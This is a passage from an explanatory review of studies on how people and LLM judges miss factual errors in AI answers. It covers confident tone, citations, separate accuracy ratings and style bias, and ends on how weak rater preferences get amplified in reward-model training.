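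The programmers still failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between these misses and participants' familiarity with the topic, although a link would have been hard to detect with only 12 participants. The programmers preferred the human answers 65% of the time and gave them an average correctness rating of 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Ten of the 12 named correctness as the main reason for their preferences.

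The study's 39% miss rate is more informative than its finding that 77% of the ChatGPT answers participants preferred were wrong. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so if participants had ignored accuracy when they chose ChatGPT, about 63% of those choices would have been wrong. A sample of about 20 choices is too small to distinguish 77% from 63%. The miss rate shows that people who cared about correctness, and had the tools to test it, often could not apply that standard because they did not see the error.

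Specialists with more time seem to pay more attention to facts. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. The experts made 260 judgments. For each one, they chose the better of two paragraph-length answers to a question and wrote an explanation, which took 15 to 30 minutes.

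Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowd raters who had judged WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of web pages. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowd raters in 20. Completeness was a deciding factor 12 times for the experts and six times for the crowd raters. The crowd raters decided on conciseness and specific detail more often than the experts did. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was whether the answer was easy to understand.

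This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the groups. They judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention everything. People are also unreliable at reporting their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiment showed. Still, the crowd raters' preference for short answers is the opposite of what Wu and Aji found, so a surface cue can have a strong influence in one rating task and the reverse effect in another.

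Experts also sometimes disagreed with each other. In the fields where more than one expert judged the same pairs, agreement ranged from fair in economics to substantial in history. Xu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to asking for overall quality, since two experts can notice the same error but disagree about how much it matters.

### Do votes match checked accuracy?

Some later studies found much better agreement between ordinary voters and careful raters. Chiang and colleagues took 160 Chatbot Arena votes on each of two match-ups, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same answers after checking facts with a search engine. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The original voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79%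 to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger than Llama-2-13B that even independent votes would often agree. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the original votes and 89.4% of one fact-checker's. Two people voting independently at those rates would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), and the actual agreement was 72.8%. With the other fact-checker, independent voting would give about 73%, and the actual figure was 77.8%. The two fact-checkers agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, well above the 79% expected from independent voting. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo match-up, the original votes agreed with the fact-checkers' votes 73.8% and 83.1% of the time, further above the 67% and 71% expected from independent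 voting. These estimates are rough because they ignore ties.

The votes identified the better model in both match-ups but understated its lead. In Elo terms, the original votes put GPT-4-Turbo about 250 points ahead of Llama-2-13B, while the fact-checkers' votes put it 330 to 370 points ahead. The original votes may be good enough for a leaderboard that only needs to rank two very unequal models, but they are much less reassuring for a reward model, which learns from the individual pairs.

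Crowd raters agree more with experts when errors are easy to see. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site that runs code written by models so that voters can try the resulting programs. Two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of the comparisons again, running all the code. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the voters was 0.61 and 0.72. Agreement between Wu and Aji's crowd and experts was 0.08 on the same kind of scale. The studies differ in many ways, including how often raters declared ties, but a crash is much easier to notice than a wrong date.

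Other recent studies compare votes with other people's opinions. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, users agreed with doctoral students 72% of the time when ties were left out, and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time. The students were giving their own preferences, so the same error could have misled both groups. *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers vote on answers based on scientific papers, reports that its votes are reliable, based on a manual review. But the reviewers counted a vote as wrong if most reviewers would probably disagree with it, so the review also measured consensus. *Search Arena* (2025) distinguishes preferred answers from correct ones more explicitly in its analysis of over 12,000 votes on answers from search-based systems.

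*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to a test of accuracy. Raters saw two final answers to a question along with the background material needed to judge them. They called 39 of the 96 comparisons a tie. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), which is clearly better than chance. However, the correctness scores came from an LLM judge, and the comparison was meant to test whether people agreed with it, so a disagreement could be the judge's mistake.

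The best evidence that accuracy drives overall votes comes from mathematics and logic questions. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) selected 1,367 such questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from the MT-Bench benchmark. Three language models scored the answers on 12 qualities, and the researchers trained a model to predict the human votes from those scores. Correctness, plausibility and completeness consistently ranked near the top in importance under SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs.

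This is evidence against the view that raters mostly ignore accuracy, but it is narrow. A wrong final answer to a math problem is relatively easy to check, and people were judging answers from 2023 models such as GPT-3.5 and the first Claude. Li and colleagues also scored a small sample of answers by hand, and found that correctness was the best predictor on MT-Bench but only the fourth best on Chatbot Arena, behind completeness, plausibility and arithmetic.

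Plausibility, one of the items on that list, is hard to separate from correctness. Li and colleagues defined it as whether an explanation sounds right, regardless of whether it is true. When GPT-4o did the scoring, plausibility was the best predictor on both sets of questions. Correct explanations usually sound right too, so a high rank for correctness could partly reflect raters' trust in what sounds right. To separate the two, a study needs answers that sound right but are wrong.

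## Do confident wording, citations and polish make errors harder to notice?

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether an assertive tone, meaning confident and authoritative wording, hides mistakes. They reused their three writing tasks but began some prompts with an extra instruction, hidden from the raters. One version asked the model for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms. The remaining prompts had no extra instruction and served as a baseline.

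The experiment covered 1,500 answers from five models, including Llama 2 13B Chat, which took the place of the human writers. Separate groups of crowd raters gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The people marking errors again had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the two groups found factual errors at these rates:

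| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Researchers | Crowd rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowd marked errors most often in the cautious answers and least often in the authoritative ones, but the researchers found about twice as many wrong answers among the authoritative ones as among the cautious ones. The researchers noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left fewer statements to get wrong.

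Complex language had no clear effect on the crowd's estimates of factual errors, which stayed close to the baseline for both simple and complex answers. It did seem to hide repetition. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers, but the crowd marked it in only 3.2%. For authoritative answers, the figures were 10.5% and 1.2%.

Raters can notice repetition without looking anything up, so reluctance to look things up can't be the whole explanation. They could also check whether an answer misrepresented the request, because the original request was on the same screen. Yet the crowd reported this error at 58% of the researchers' rate when the answer was cautious and at 13% when it was authoritative.

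### Better at finding errors, or just more suspicious?

The last column of the table looks like the share of errors that the crowd caught, but it isn't quite that. Crowd raters also mark some correct answers as wrong. If a share π of the answers contain an error, raters notice it with probability d, and they wrongly mark a correct answer with probability f, then

crowd rate = dπ + f(1 − π)

and dividing by π gives

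crowd rate ÷ true rate = d + f(1 − π)/π

For the cautious answers, π is 0.125 and (1 − π)/π is 7, so even a few false alarms matter a lot. If crowd raters wrongly marked 5% of the correct cautious answers, false alarms would account for 35 of the 57 percentage points, and the raters would have caught only about 22% of the real errors, roughly the baseline ratio. A cautious tone might make people more suspicious without making them any better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

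False alarms can only raise the ratio, so they can't explain why it is so low for authoritative answers. If the researchers' error rate is right, the crowd caught at most 9% of the errors in those answers.

That figure combines the judgments of several people. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict among four raters and averaged ties. If they did the same here, and raters worked independently, each rater would have to notice about 30% of the errors to produce the baseline figure of 21%, and a little under 20% to produce the 9% figure. Individual raters may therefore have noticed more errors than the table suggests.

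The error rates from the researchers' own checks are based on few answers. Their percentages match 12 wrong answers out of 59 at baseline, 6 out of 48 with the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 with the authoritative one. With numbers this small, the true error rate among authoritative answers could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 37%. The gap between the cautious and authoritative ratios is still too large to be explained by chance, but the baseline is not clearly different from either. The verdicts are also estimates, since the researchers may have missed errors and described their checks as not strictly unbiased.

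A bigger problem is that the hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their style. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe, but under the cautious instruction it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Dropping the refusals may have left cautious answers to easier requests, and errors in those answers could have been easier or harder to spot than errors in the authoritative ones.

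### Does an assertive answer get a better score?

Overall scores rose with assertiveness. The correlation was 0.68, so a linear fit on assertiveness would account for a little under half of the variation in scores. The correlation between overall scores and complexity was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues left open whether confident wording raises scores or whether people perceive good answers as more assertive.

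Quality may itself make answers seem assertive, given how assertiveness was rated. The rating form labelled the attribute "persuasiveness", and raters were asked how assertive and persuasive the response was. Product descriptions are meant to persuade, so a persuasive one is usually good. Some correlation between these ratings and quality would therefore appear even if raters were not swayed by confident wording.

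The hidden instructions are better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers chose the tone. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, while authoritative and complex ones scored only slightly above the baseline, so sounding unsure apparently lowered scores more than sounding certain raised them. Part of that penalty was deserved, since someone who asks for a sloe gin recipe and gets directions for ordinary gin has good reason to be unhappy, whatever the tone.

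### Changing only the wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Critical or Compliant?*, changing a few words of an answer and leaving the rest alone. Each of 800 workers from Mechanical Turk saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behavior was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out an important step, contradicted itself, or mentioned something that wasn't in the picture. The researchers randomly gave each piece of reasoning a neutral tone, a hedged one with words such as "might" and "perhaps", or a confident one with words such as "definitely" and "obvious".

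The workers first judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They said it did 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The effect of tone was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences in Hosking and colleagues' table.

The averages by tone seem to include sound chains of reasoning as well as flawed ones. Workers reported an error in 39% of the chains with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, an average of about 58%. The averages by tone are well below that, which makes sense only if they also count the sound chains, where workers raised a false alarm 15.5% of the time. So part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms.

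False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole 10-point gap between the hedged and confident versions, because sound reasoning made up only roughly a quarter of the items. Even if hedging had doubled the false-alarm rate to 31% and confident wording had cut it to zero, that would explain only about 8 of the 10 points. Park and colleagues also found that tone made the most difference when a step was missing, which was already the hardest flaw to notice. When a step is missing, there is no wrong statement for the reader to spot, and the same is presumably true when a chatbot's answer leaves out an important exception.

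Confident wording did not significantly change how much workers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. However, the study was probably too small to detect the expected effect, so this is weak evidence that overall ratings are unaffected when a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. Among workers who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.12 for those who didn't. If a confident tone leads 10% of workers to miss an error they would otherwise have reported, average trust should rise by only about 0.1 points. Average trust was 0.14 points higher with the confident tone than with the hedged one, but each average had a margin of error of nearly 0.2.

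As expected if they hadn't noticed the error, workers who missed the flaw also trusted the system about as much as workers who had seen sound reasoning, whose average rating was 3.23. However, Park and colleagues could not assign people to notice errors, so workers may have distrusted the system before they found the flaw. Workers found fault with sound reasoning more often when they disliked its conclusion, a halo effect in reverse. They reported an error 4% of the time when the verdict matched the accepted answer and 27% of the time when it didn't.

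Moral judgments about pictures differ from factual questions, which people can usually look up. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) is closer in subject because it varied the confidence and detail of AI answers in a fact-checking task. The AI always answered correctly, though, so the study can show how wording changes beliefs but not whether wording hides mistakes.

### The cost of sounding unsure

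In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions about little-known capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening was confident ("I'm certain it's") or plain ("The answer is"), and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged ("I think it's"). Readers take a plain statement as a confident one, even without a word like "definitely".

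This agrees with the overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where cautious wording lowered scores more than authoritative wording raised them. In Park and colleagues' experiment, however, error reports changed more between neutral and confident wording than between hedged and neutral wording. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a person can decide whether to rely on an answer without considering whether it contains an error.

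In further versions of the game, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the full answers and told them after each of 50 rounds whether their choice had been right. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

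Another group saw five confident but wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. They relied on wrong confident answers 73% of the time. In the rounds where the wording was dependable, they still chose correctly only 86% of the time, while a group that saw hedged but correct answers instead recovered to 98%. Feedback helped, as it had in Sah and colleagues' experiment, but people kept choosing less accurately after a few confident mistakes.

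Real preference data show a much weaker version of the same pattern, with a mild dislike of hedging but no preference for emphatic certainty. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose text with neither kind of expression slightly more often than text with either.

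The dislike of hedging may be partly justified. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and state how certain they were, 53% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore have had reason to prefer confident answers. But 47% of the confident answers were wrong, so a rater who took confidence as proof would have accepted many errors.

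### Citations that few people open

Unlike tone, citations give readers a way to check an answer, but they help only if readers open them. The votes on search-based systems in *Search Arena* offer a large but indirect test. *Search Arena* added the difference in the number of citations to a Bradley-Terry regression and found a coefficient of 0.209. On the study's normalized scale, an answer that leads by one unit in citations would win about 55% of the votes in an otherwise even contest.

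Voters seem to have given irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as citations that supported the claims. For about 780 conversations, the researchers downloaded the cited pages and had a language model label each one as supporting the claim next to it, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones 0.27. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect, though if they were rare, an effect would have been hard to detect.

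There are less worrying explanations for part of this. Longer answers contain more claims and tend to have more links, and voters on the site preferred longer answers. Systems that read more web pages cite more of them and may also give better answers. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that took in more search results won 63.9% of its contests, compared with 57.6% for one that took in fewer. Some labels may also be wrong, and labeling good citations as irrelevant would bring the two coefficients closer together. *Search Arena* treats all of these relationships as correlations.

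Answers that linked to programming sites, blogs or social media tended to get more votes, and answers that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer. The researchers looked at rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and suggested that the articles were often too broad, or out of date for questions about recent events, which would be a sensible reason to vote against those answers.

The study has only weak evidence about formatting. Voters comparing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search leaned toward the version without search for tasks such as editing text, and that version used lists and headings more often in these answers. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the votes don't show whether neat formatting made anyone overlook a mistake.

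Two experiments assigned citations at random, so their results can't be explained by better answers having more citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions each and rated their trust in the answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to relevant pages, while others got random links taken from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, whereas in the Search Arena votes, answers with more citations tended to get more support.

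The links appeared as bare numbers, and participants could see the web address by moving the mouse over one. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. Random and relevant links looked identical until then, so the people who checked presumably account for the difference in trust between answers with random links and answers with relevant ones. Participants placed less trust in the answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues took this to mean that people check when they already have doubts, but finding a link to an unrelated page would also lower trust.

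Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger test with 4,927 American adults, using Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding references made participants trust the answers more, and invalid references, such as invented or broken ones, increased trust as much as valid ones did. The trust scale included a direct question about accuracy, so participants were judging whether the answer was correct and not only how much they liked it.

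Li and Aral also colored parts of some answers to show how certain the AI was, with orange for low certainty and green for high. As with hedged wording, this made people trust the whole answer less, even when it included green passages as well as orange ones. A developer who chose designs by how much people trusted them would keep the fake references and remove the warnings.

Participants who saw AI answers with references clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw AI answers without them. Some of the extra clicks may have happened because there was more to click on, but the difference is still a reason not to assume that citations always make people less careful.

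Neither experiment measured whether people missed an error because of a citation. To test this, researchers would have to show people a wrong answer, add an invented reference for half of them, and count how many in each group report the mistake. Researchers already make this kind of edit to test LLM judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) added book citations, web references and quotations from famous people, following a method from Guiming Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024).

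## Does asking about accuracy separately solve the problem?

When raters answer only a single overall question, polish can make up for errors. Asking about accuracy separately should help when raters notice an error but give it too little weight, because they can then report it, but it should not help when they miss the error. Separate questions are therefore also a way to find out why a wrong answer got a good rating.

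### Three verdicts instead of one

Wu and Aji tested separate ratings on the same planted errors they had used to test overall choices. In their Multi-Elo Rating System, raters choose which answer is more accurate, which is more helpful and which has better language, and each choice counts toward a separate Elo rating. Accuracy covers facts and logical consistency, helpfulness covers relevance and depth, and language covers clarity, grammar and tone. The idea comes from machine translation, where researchers often rate how fluent a translation is separately from how well it conveys the meaning.

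Asking about accuracy separately did not make the crowd raters better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On accuracy alone, they gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955, so the correct answer would win about 51 of every 100 votes. In their overall choices, the same two kinds of answer were 33 points apart, or about 55 votes in 100. If the raters had noticed the errors but forgiven them in their overall choices, the gap should have grown when they were asked only about accuracy.

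Length also affected the accuracy ratings. The crowd rated long correct answers at 1056 for accuracy, 93 points above short correct ones, although neither contained factual errors and raters could mark two answers as equally accurate. Some raters may have taken "accurate" to mean "thorough". The experts also rated the long answers higher, by 140 points on accuracy and 133 overall. But they were better at spotting factual errors, and their accuracy ratings closely matched their overall ones. Wu and Aji took this match as a sign that the experts had also put accuracy first in their overall choices.

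GPT-4's judgments changed far more. Wu and Aji tried two versions of the accuracy question, one in a prompt of its own and one in a prompt that also covered helpfulness and language:

| Kind of answer | Overall choice | Accuracy, asked alone | Accuracy, asked with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1482 | 1200 | 1284 |
| Correct, short | 1096 | 1158 | 1146 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1415 | 1120 | 1221 |
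| Several minor factual errors, long | 1206 | 993 | 1054 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 861 | 794 | 805 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 771 | 1018 | 911 |

GPT-4 ranked short correct answers below long answers with several minor errors when it judged overall quality. When it judged only accuracy, short correct answers ranked second among the 12 kinds of answer, behind long correct ones. Answers with grammar mistakes scored 90 points below long answers with major errors in the overall ratings, but 224 points above them on accuracy.

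The separate question helped because GPT-4 was already detecting many of the errors but giving them too little weight in its overall choices. Wu and Aji read its explanations for those choices and found that it sometimes preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one even when it had detected the errors. Asking about accuracy alone removed much of this underweighting. The test may have been easy, since GPT-4 had written most of the planted errors itself.

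The improvement was smaller when one prompt covered all three qualities, although that prompt told GPT-4 to judge each one independently. The gap between long and short correct answers was 42 points when GPT-4 judged accuracy alone and 138 when it judged everything together. Wu and Aji suggested that judgments made at the same time influence each other, and used the separate prompts for their main results.

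The human raters, however, only saw all three questions on one screen, the format that worked less well for GPT-4. Giving each question to different raters might have made the accuracy ratings less dependent on length. It would probably have helped less with the crowd's trouble with major errors, which looks more like inattention. Both the crowd and the experts struggled to recognize spelling and grammar mistakes even on the language question, where there was nothing to look up.

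### A poor impression spreads

Hosking and colleagues were more explicit about keeping criteria apart. Their form had a yes-or-no question for each type of error, and the instructions explained, for example, that a response with correct information unrelated to the request should pass on factuality and self-contradiction but fail on relevance. The swapped answers used as attention checks fit this example almost exactly, yet raters marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often.

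Raters did not mark the swapped answers down more often for repetition, refusal or bad formatting, which are mostly faults they can see at a glance. Their general impression of an answer seems to have affected their marks most where checking was hardest, which fits a halo effect. The factual marks may have another explanation, since a summary of one news story, placed under a different story, can look like a list of false statements about the second one. Hosking and colleagues had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, but some may have compared the summary with the story anyway. That would not explain why raters also thought the swapped answers contradicted themselves.

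The swapped answers show that a bad impression can make an answer seem less accurate. The experiment on tone suggests that a good impression can make an answer seem more accurate, since the raters who marked so few of the errors in authoritative answers were answering a separate question about factual accuracy. Missed errors are clearly common even when raters are asked about accuracy separately. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study and the workers in Beck and colleagues' study also had to judge correctness directly, and both groups missed many errors.

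Filling in a checklist may still make raters give more weight to the errors they do notice. That would explain why, in Hosking and colleagues' study, the overall scores from raters who checked for errors tracked errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Hosking and colleagues called this a priming effect.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers made the comparison. The same people filled in the checklist and gave the scores, and someone who has just ticked "factually incorrect" will probably take off points, if only to be consistent. Raters without the checklist may have noticed other errors, or disagreed about what counted as one. A fairer test would compare both sets of scores with errors identified by someone outside both groups, such as those the researchers found in their own checks.

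Raters with the checklist were not consistently harsher. Averaged over the five sources of text, their scores were slightly lower than those of raters without it in the first experiment (3.59 versus 3.65) and slightly higher in the second (3.60 versus 3.53). The checklist may have affected the ranking in the first experiment. The human-written texts, which had the highest rate of marked factual errors, ranked third among raters without the checklist and last among raters with it. But they were last by only 0.01 points, so this is weak evidence at most.

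### Giving language models a list of criteria

Researchers can test many more variations on LLM judges than on people, because each LLM judgment costs little. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older version of GPT-4. They rewrote the judge's instructions so that it first gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict. They told the judge not to mix the criteria or favor longer answers, but did not specify how much each criterion should count.

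The judges' overall scores followed their style scores almost perfectly. Averaged over four judges, the correlations with the overall score were:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures come from comparing the scores of whole models, so they don't show how much weight judges gave to each criterion. A model that writes well usually gets more facts right too, so correctness could correlate highly with the overall score even if the judges ignored it. For the same reason, the figure for style doesn't prove that style alone decided the overall verdicts. A judge might have formed one general impression of an answer and reported it as both the style rating and the overall verdict.

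The definitions make the figures even harder to interpret. Style included varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, and the instructions discouraged unnecessary lists, so a high style score did not just reflect formatting. Correctness covered facts, but also typos and whether the answer followed instructions.

Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because they made one kind of change at a time. They took the highest-scoring model's answers and altered one important fact in each by hand, for instance by changing a claim that something always happens to one that it never does. In separate versions, they had GPT-4o-mini make the answers repetitive, compressed or sarcastic without changing any facts. Wrong facts lowered the model's score by 13%, repetitive wording by 8%, compression by 63% and sarcasm by 96%. A model that won 40% of its comparisons would therefore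 win about 35% with a wrong fact in every answer, and fewer than 2% with a sarcastic tone.

However, the changes were not equally large. A wrong fact may take up only one sentence, whereas the whole answer was made sarcastic, and GPT-4o-mini was told to make it obnoxious and irritating. Many people would also reject an answer that insulted them. Compression may have removed useful detail. Because the losses are in the overall score, it's unclear whether the judge missed the altered facts or noticed them and gave them little weight. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that may well have missed many of them.

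A newer benchmark, SciStyleBench, has separate measures for sensitivity to style and recognition of substance. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 research ideas from conference papers and used a language model to prepare 15 versions of each. Some versions differed only in style, for example by being wordier, grander or more confident. In others, the researchers changed the substance by removing the support for the idea, adding a logical flaw or adding real detail. A few combined the two, such as a flawed idea in very confident language. The LLM judges scored novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity separately, and Ji and colleagues calculated three measures from the scores:

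- The Style Bias Index is the average size of the change in score when only the style changes. Its published formula subtracts the score of a plain version twice, but these terms cancel, leaving the average of |score of restyled version − score of paraphrase|. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language scores higher than a weak one in persuasive language.

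A low Style Bias Index means little by itself, because a judge could get one by giving every idea the same score. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, came close to this when it also received abstracts from the relevant field. Its Style Bias Index was only 0.08, but its other two scores were zero.

Four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566 on the Style Bias Index, 0.504 on substance recognition and 0.554 on adversarial wins. A tie counts as a failure, so a recognition rate of about a half does not mean the judges were guessing. Recognition also varied widely between judges. With no background papers, Qwen3.5-4B recognized the better substance 86% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2%.

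Scoring five qualities separately did not keep style out of the scores. Clarity scores changed the most when the style changed, by 1.185 points on average, which is reasonable because style affects clarity. But feasibility scores changed the second most, by 0.702 points, even though grander wording doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out. A few of the changes may have been deserved, because the rewriting sometimes altered more than style. Two people checked 320 pairs and found that it had preserved the substance in 93.1% of them and the apparent quality in 90.9%.

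Telling the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring barely helped. It raised substance recognition from 0.504 to 0.551 and made the Style Bias Index slightly worse. Ji and colleagues got much better results with a separate small model trained to identify a text's style and what the judge should discount. With this information, substance recognition rose to 0.759 and adversarial wins to 0.899, but the Style Bias Index fell only to 0.501. The extra model therefore mostly helped judges recognize substance and did little to steady their scores when the style changed. It may be less useful for styles that the benchmark doesn't include.

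Human raters may respond differently to such instructions, since their tastes differ from those of LLM judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting (such as headings, bold text and lists) to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people chose it 57% of the time on average, which is hard to distinguish from no preference in such a small sample.

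### Who decides how much accuracy counts?

Developers also collect separate scores for training. HelpSteer2, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2024, contains human ratings of each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Unlike an overall choice, such a rating preserves the difference between a wrong answer and a curt one. But a developer who wants to train a model to give better answers usually has to combine the ratings at some point, typically as a weighted sum:

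combined score = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × helpfulness + …

Equal weights look neutral, but the result depends on how many other criteria are on the form. Suppose that a correct answer beats a polished wrong one by 2 points on correctness and trails it by 1 point on each of k other criteria. With equal weights, the correct answer's average lead is

(2 − k)/(k + 1)

Suppose one answer scores two points higher than another on accuracy but one point lower on every other criterion, and all criteria are weighted equally. Its average score is half a point higher if there is one other criterion, the same if there are two, and 0.4 points lower if there are four. Adding a question about tone to the form therefore makes accuracy count for less, perhaps unintentionally.

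A developer could instead estimate the weights from people's overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Dongyoung Go and others that breaks an overall preference into several features and learns how to combine them. Learned weights help us understand raters, but using them for training brings back the original problem. If people give factual errors too little weight in their overall judgments, a formula fitted to those judgments will too. The regression in Hosking and colleagues' own study shows what such a formula could look like.

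Another option is to reject any answer that falls below a minimum score for correctness and compare the rest on other qualities. This stops good style from making up for a serious error, but someone has to set the minimum, and a strict one would reject a long, useful answer because of one trivial mistake. The right balance also depends on the request. Wu and Aji pointed out that a detailed explanation of black holes may be accurate but useless to an eight-year-old, while a draft email with a wrong detail can still be useful. They recommended keeping the ratings separate.

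Feuer and colleagues wanted developers to state their criteria openly so that others could criticize them. They also warned that models might learn to score well on the published criteria without improving in the ways the criteria are meant to capture. Even so, choosing the weights openly has an advantage over an overall rating, in which each rater chooses them privately and nobody can inspect the choice.

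Choosing better weights helps only if the accuracy ratings contain information about accuracy. In the earlier example of a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one, polish was worth 0.5 points, and the error cost 2 points if the rater noticed it, with probability d. Suppose that polish now counts toward helpfulness and the error toward accuracy, and that the good impression also adds h points to the accuracy rating. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of w, the polished wrong answer leads on average by

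0.5 + w(h − 2d)

When every rater notices the error and there is no halo effect (d = 1, h = 0), any weight on accuracy above 0.25 puts the correct answer ahead. Separate questions can repair underweighting in this case because the raters have recorded the error and the developer can decide how much it should count. If only one rater in five notices the error, the weight has to be above 1.25 because those few ratings have to make up for all the others. If polish also adds 0.5 points to the accuracy rating, no weight is large enough, because more weight increases the wrong answer's lead.

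The crowd raters in Wu and Aji's study were close to that last case, because length affected their accuracy ratings far more than major errors did. A developer who gave those accuracy ratings more weight would mainly be rewarding length.

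## What do models learn when they are trained on overall judgments?

Even a slight preference among raters for length or polish can have a large effect on a model trained on their ratings. The reward model can magnify the preference, and the language model that learns from the reward model can magnify it again.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose that raters choose the more polished of two answers 55.7% of the time, and that their other reasons vary from question to question. A reward model learns patterns that hold across many questions. Polish is easy to learn because headings look much the same whatever the topic. Accuracy is harder because recognizing a wrong date requires knowing the right one. A reward model that learned only the preference for polish would score the more polished answer slightly higher in every pair, even though raters chose it in only about 56 pairs out of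 100.

The developer then trains the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Under the loss function that reward models use, a 55.7% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.23. If β is 0.1, the odds of a polished answer grow by a factor of e^2.3, or about 10. A model that originally polished half of its answers would then polish 91% of them. Real training doesn't fully reach the ideal solution, but it changes the probabilities in the same direction.

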